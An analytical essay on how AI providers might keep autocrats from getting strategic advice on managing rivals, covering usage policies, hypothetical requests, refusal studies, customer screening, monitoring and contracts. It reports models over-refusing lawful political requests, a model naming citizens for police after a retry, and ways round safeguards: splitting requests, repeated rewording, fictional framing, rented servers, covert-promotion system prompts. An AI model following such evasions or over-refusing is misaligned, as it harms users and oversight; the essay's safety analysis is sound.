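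Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, customers need the company's approval to use its models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. They may not use the models to profile people from private information without authorisation, classify individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, interfere with anyone's human rights, or conduct political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI also says in its principles for national security work that it won't help governments retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights, or get around elections and oversight.

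Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar limits. The company prohibits surveillance and profiling without consent, including dossiers on activists, journalists and dissidents. Gizmodo also quotes the company's ban on identifying content for a government to censor.

Anthropic has become more permissive than OpenAI on political work. It previously banned lobbying and the promotion of any candidate, party or position. Since September 2025, it has instead prohibited uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters.

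Anthropic's equivalent of a model specification is Claude's constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to help anyone, including the company itself, concentrate power illegitimately. As of December 2024, Google's list of prohibited uses banned tracking or monitoring people without their consent.

Most of these rules protect citizens from governments, and few cover a ruler's relations with his own generals, who may have carried out much of the repression themselves.

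Some of the candidate rules in the appendix to *AI-Enabled Coups* deal with AI that can advise on deals and alliances. Davidson and colleagues suggest training AI systems to obey the law and to follow only orders that fit the official purpose of the institution using them. A government's AI should serve the public, not the private or political interests of an official or a party.

These rules were written mainly with democracies in mind. In a dictatorship, a rule to obey the law restricts a plotting general more than the ruler, who can change the law. The rule about official purposes has a similar weakness if a ministry's official purpose includes protecting the ruler.

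Davidson and colleagues also recommend making strategic skills available to the public wherever possible, so that nobody has exclusive access to them. A provider that followed this advice would try to stop rulers from getting better help than their opponents, rather than keep political strategy from everyone.

### Five requests

The rules are easier to judge by applying them to particular requests.

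These rules would all allow a model to answer a student who asks why purges follow failed coups. A ruler could also learn something from the answer, but he could already find it in published research.

A party leader might ask a model how to keep partners in an elected coalition. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Private advice about cabinet posts seems to fall outside that definition, and outside Anthropic's current restrictions too. Under the rules that Davidson and colleagues propose, the leader could probably ask on her party's account but not on a ministry's. Her question closely resembles an autocrat's, since both leaders want to know who might leave and what would keep them. But her partners can leave without fear of prison, and voters can remove her.

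A risk firm might ask a model how stable a named regime is. Investors and aid agencies need such assessments, and the rules don't prohibit them. But the firm's client might be the regime itself. OpenAI requires approval for uses with intelligence purposes, but doesn't make clear whether that covers a private firm that sells its analysis to a government.

A ministry might ask which of its officers may defect. This request conflicts most clearly with the rules because it involves national security and probably means profiling people without their consent. But OpenAI can approve exceptions for particular partners, and democracies also check whether their officers are spying for someone else. A provider that allowed such checks would need to know whether "disloyal" meant disloyal to the country or to the ruler. The rule about official purposes would help only if the ministry's legal duties made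 that distinction.

A palace aide might ask a model how to divide a ruler's rivals, calling them A, B and C and describing their ambitions and grievances without sharing private records. He isn't asking for surveillance, propaganda or anything clearly illegal, so a provider would have little to object to under the usage policies. A model that followed Claude's constitution, or the rule against serving an official's private interests, should refuse if it knew whom the aide worked for. But the aide could hide this by saying the rivals were company directors or characters in a novel.

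One workable rule might be to refuse advice about identifiable people whom the person asking could punish. This would allow the first three requests and block the ministry's, unless the provider had approved it. It would block the aide's only if he revealed enough about the rivals and his employer. A stricter rule would block more aides, but also novelists and company directors.

### Training models to refuse

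Developers train models to refuse forbidden requests by rewarding refusals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about getting AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, notes that such training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour. A rule against helping autocrats would depend on the same techniques.

Anthropic's account of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 shows that Claude refused some harmful requests but helped with others. It refused to help a Chinese operation with covert interrogation. In another case, it refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest, but when the user tried again, it named ten private citizens for the police to control. An Iranian user who asked directly for obviously malicious software was refused nine times out of ten, but had more success after splitting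 the work into smaller tasks.

Splitting up a request for strategic advice would be even easier. The aide could ask about A's likely ambitions on Monday and B's grievances on Tuesday, then combine the answers himself.

An operator can also change how a model behaves by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's question. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested this as part of a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes. The study measured how far 17 models from America, Europe, China and Russia supported aggression approved by authority, submission to authority, and strict adherence to tradition. The benchmark combines 15 psychological questionnaires, 120 scenarios in which a model chooses what to do, and 1,000 realistic writing tasks about politics.

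All the models agreed with a substantial share of authoritarian statements in the questionnaires. They expressed such views much less often in the realistic tasks, in at most about 8 per cent of responses from the finished models. But a simple system prompt telling them to secretly promote authoritarian views made 15 of the 17 more authoritarian. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused outright, and the Russian model YandexGPT 5, whose answers hardly changed, for reasons Einwiller and colleagues can't explain.

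The benchmark measures models' opinions, which don't show how well they would advise a ruler. A model could strongly favour democracy and still tell a dictator accurately which general was most likely to rebel. A ruler's office that built its own application would write the system prompt. The experiment suggests that most models change their political behaviour when an operator instructs them to, although it doesn't show that they would then give good advice.

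### Refusals that protect a ruler

A provider can also train a model to refuse the ruler's opponents. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, examined whether refusals follow the same priorities as Chinese censorship. Earlier research had found that Chinese censors often tolerate criticism of the government but suppress posts that could help people act together. Liu and colleagues tested ten models with requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused:

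| Models | Activity in China | In a foreign democracy | In a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked for the same help in Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the user towards official channels.

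The Chinese models also refused 59.7 per cent of requests that involved organising people, compared with 32.6 per cent of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. This pattern makes sense for a ruler who fears coordination, because people who learn to organise for him could later organise against him.

The Chinese models imitated state censorship imperfectly. They refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone, although three of the four could almost always tell criticism from organising when asked to classify the requests. A ruler who silences harmless criticism loses information about what people dislike. In Chinese, the models evaded requests more often than they refused them outright, so counting only refusals would understate the restriction.

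Liu and colleagues can't say whether Chinese regulation, the training data or the developers' general caution caused the pattern. When they compared political and non-political harmful requests across the two countries' models, they found no statistically clear evidence that Chinese models singled out the political ones. The experiment with the city names is stronger evidence, because each model answered otherwise identical requests.

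Such refusals could give a ruler nearly exclusive access to advice on organising, if officers and activists had only a model that wouldn't discuss it while the ruler used an unrestricted one. But users can get round the restrictions with some effort. An automated program that reworded each request up to 64 times got help with 74.5 per cent of the political requests that the Chinese models had first refused in English. Ordinary users might give up after far fewer attempts.

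### Screening customers and countries

A provider can refuse to serve some customers, whatever they ask for. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in certain countries, and it banned 16 accounts run by Iranian security units partly for breaking that rule. OpenAI reviews customers who want to use its models for national security and requires approval for services that resell direct access to those models.

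Screening customers avoids having to recognise harmful questions, but a determined customer can hide his location. Anthropic describes a team of Russian drone developers who got past its geographical controls by routing traffic through rented servers. An aide with a foreign credit card and a private account would probably find it no harder. Screening works better for large official contracts, where the provider knows who is paying.

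Even when a provider knows who the customer is, it must decide which governments to accept. OpenAI gives priority to the United States and its allies, but acknowledges that some important partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those, it weighs strategic interests alongside human rights and oversight, which leaves room to serve a friendly autocrat. The decision is difficult because the same government can use AI for both covert influence and ordinary public services. Anthropic traced a covert influence operation to Emirati officials in 2026, but the United Arab Emirates also uses AI for permits and nurseries.

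Refusing to serve autocracies would not prevent every authoritarian use of AI, because democracies can use it in authoritarian ways too. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, mostly for policing and surveillance, in America, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. In both democratic and autocratic states, they found features that help authoritarian practices, including human checks that staff ignored. They did not study strategic advice or rulers' survival, but their findings suggest that a provider should consider what a particular ministry will do with a model and who can stop it, as well as how the country chooses its leaders.

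### Terms in government contracts

When a provider sells to a government, it can put limits in the contract. In its agreement with the US Department of War, OpenAI ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. None of these limits would stop an official from asking for advice about his rivals and then acting on it himself.

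Davidson and colleagues propose a contract term saying that government AI must not serve the interests of ruling officials or their parties. They think contracts have an advantage over internal rules because a government can't change a contract alone. But a provider still has to find out when a government breaks the contract. OpenAI accepts that it may see little of what happens in highly sensitive settings, and relies partly on public officials with the authority to inspect the system.

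OpenAI says that it should not deploy powerful systems where nobody suitable can meaningfully oversee them. Most autocrats have no independent inspectors, so if OpenAI applied this principle strictly, it could do almost no national security work for them. The principle would restrict this work much less if OpenAI accepted an inspector whom the ruler had appointed and could dismiss.

Providers can loosen contracts as well as tighten them. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* reproduces a clause that lets Anthropic adjust its restrictions for certain governments if it judges the safeguards adequate. This may be reasonable for a democracy's intelligence service, but it also means that readers of the public policy can't know exactly what a particular government is allowed to do.

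### Monitoring use and banning accounts

Providers can look for past misuse by using software to flag suspicious conversations and having staff review them. Davidson and colleagues recommend this because some misuse becomes clear only across many conversations.

Most of the alarms from a provider's filter would be false, as in a search for plotters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider handles a million political conversations a week and that 50 of them help a ruler manage his supporters. A filter that catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest would flag 40 real cases and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

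Looking at whole accounts rather than single conversations can greatly reduce false alarms. If reviewers examined only accounts with at least three flags among ten political conversations, the filter would wrongly select about one in 70,000 typical harmless accounts, assuming its errors are independent. They would not be independent for a scholar of coups, who would trigger the filter repeatedly for the same reason. Reviewers would struggle to distinguish her from a palace aide without reading what she had written.

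Anthropic's investigations show that monitoring can uncover state activity. The two Iranian units it banned had built surveillance tools with Claude's help, and Anthropic found evidence that they also vetted candidates for official posts. The vetting is the known case closest to the ministry's request, although Anthropic doesn't report that Claude judged the candidates. A separate user near one of the units prepared propaganda about the succession to the supreme leader.

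Banning an account often comes too late. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the service was already running the system on its own computers with a local AI model. Advice is even harder to take back. A ruler may need only one answer, such as which general to promote, and he still has it after the provider closes his account.

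Monitoring may do more good by deterring autocrats than by catching them, since an autocrat would rather not tell an American company which generals he fears. But he may instead switch to an open-weight model that he can run privately.

### Publishing what they find

Companies also publish reports about the users they have banned, which help other providers look for the same people. OpenAI told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned to its platform, and Anthropic found and removed a related account that was producing fake grassroots support for a Kenyan minister. The Record reported that in October 2026, OpenAI announced it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. Those campaigns were propaganda aimed at the public, not advice to a ruler about his coalition.

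The reports don't show how often autocrats ask for such advice. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, weapons and the copying of its models. Strategic advice isn't a category, so investigators may not have looked for it. The company also chose cases that were notable rather than typical. A ruler's aide who asked a few questions about managing a coalition would leave none of the fake accounts or malicious software that led investigators to other users.

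Publicity may embarrass a government, as it embarrassed some human consultants, but the government can open new accounts. Other users could also learn from detailed reports what to avoid. Providers can reduce this risk by sharing technical details only with each other, although outsiders then have less evidence to judge whether a ban was fair.

### Objections to provider control

Refusals can hurt people who study autocrats or have to deal with them. A diplomat may need to know whether a defence minister is likely to break with the president, and an exiled journalist may want to explain a purge. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, American models refused nearly a quarter of the lawful requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere. This suggests that caution about an authoritarian country can hurt its citizens instead of its rulers.

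The rarer requests from autocrats are, the more harmless requests a stricter model refuses for each extra one it stops. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 questions about a regime's insiders come from autocrats or their aides. A strict model refuses 95 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the others, while a more lenient one refuses 70 per cent and 5 per cent. On average, the strict model stops 2.5 more requests from autocrats or their aides but also refuses about 5,500 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,200 for each extra request it stops.

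A provider that restricts such advice could reduce the burden on scholars and diplomats by verifying them and giving them fuller answers. That would help people at well-known universities and embassies more than a researcher inside an autocracy, who might be in danger if anyone recorded her name. It seems less harmful to give everyone general answers and require checks only for detailed assessments of living people's loyalty, though this would still inconvenience some honest users.

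Another objection is that a company has no right to decide which governments are legitimate. OpenAI largely agrees, arguing that the democratic process should settle the most consequential questions about government use of AI, with companies helping to inform those decisions. But a dictatorship has no such process, so in practice the decision would pass to the government of the provider's home country, which may want to keep a friendly dictator in power.

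Even if the rules are better written, somebody still has to interpret them. Davidson and colleagues consider training a model to follow the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, to predict what a committee would decide, or to interpret the text by itself. The first two options could give the writers or the committee too much power, and with the third, the model might accept a loophole. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing the rules beforehand on a very large number of difficult cases.

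A provider can turn down an autocrat without a complete theory of legitimacy, just as a consultant can. But a provider with millions of customers has much more influence than a consultant. Davidson and colleagues point out that if officers came to depend on a single AI adviser, whoever controlled it could have every copy tell them to support a coup. They also want models to be truthful about what they are doing. By that standard, a provider should refuse an autocrat openly rather than secretly give him bad advice, even if bad advice would bring him down sooner. If a provider secretly misled one government, every other user would have reason to wonder whether it was misleading them too.

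Governments can also try to force a provider to change its rules. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept the restrictions, so pressure doesn't always work. But the designation threatened its business with the government, and a smaller company might have given in. An autocrat has more power over a provider in his own country, where he can threaten its staff as well as its contracts.

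Public rules make government pressure on providers easier to notice, and having several independent providers makes it harder for one government to control them all. Legislation could offer firmer protection in democracies, but it would do little in a country where the ruler writes the laws. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests preparing proposals now, because a future crisis or scandal may create an opportunity to pass them.

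### What a direct test would measure

No one has published a test of these safeguards against requests to manage a ruler's coalition. The closest is Dictatorship Eval, a benchmark by Andrew Hall that Liu and colleagues adapted. Its 96 requests cover election manipulation, press censorship, military coups, surveillance, suppression of the opposition, personality cults, the erosion of democracy and ethnic persecution. But a ruler can keep his generals content without doing any of these things. Hall also found that models which refused a direct request sometimes complied when he disguised it.

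A direct test would use requests like the five above and change one detail at a time, much as Liu and colleagues changed the city names. Researchers could keep the facts about three rivals the same and vary whether a student, an elected leader or a palace aide was asking. They would measure how often the model refused each one, counting refusals of the student against the model. They would also check whether the model still refused when the aide disguised his purpose or spread his questions over a month, and whether the provider's monitoring detected these attempts.

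The test would also have to measure the quality of the advice. Refusing to give advice does little to protect people if the advice is useless or an open-weight model would give the same answer. Researchers could disguise real cases that happened after a model's training ended, then ask people with and without access to the model to predict which minister would break with the ruler. They should compare the closed model with the best open-weight model and with an experienced specialist, since a ruler could use either instead.

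Small benefits would be hard to detect. If specialists picked the right minister in 30 per cent of cases without AI and 35 per cent with it, researchers would need about 1,400 cases in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If AI raised the figure to 50 per cent, they would need only about 93 in each group. There haven't been enough recent coups even for that, so researchers would have to include resignations, party splits and reshuffles, which are more common but less dangerous.

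A test of how well a model predicts defections also could not show whether the ruler would have stayed in power longer by following its advice. Specialists could rate the advice without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, but they disagree about measures as basic as naming an heir. Researchers could therefore learn whether a model helps people anticipate disloyalty long before they could learn whether it helps a ruler survive it.
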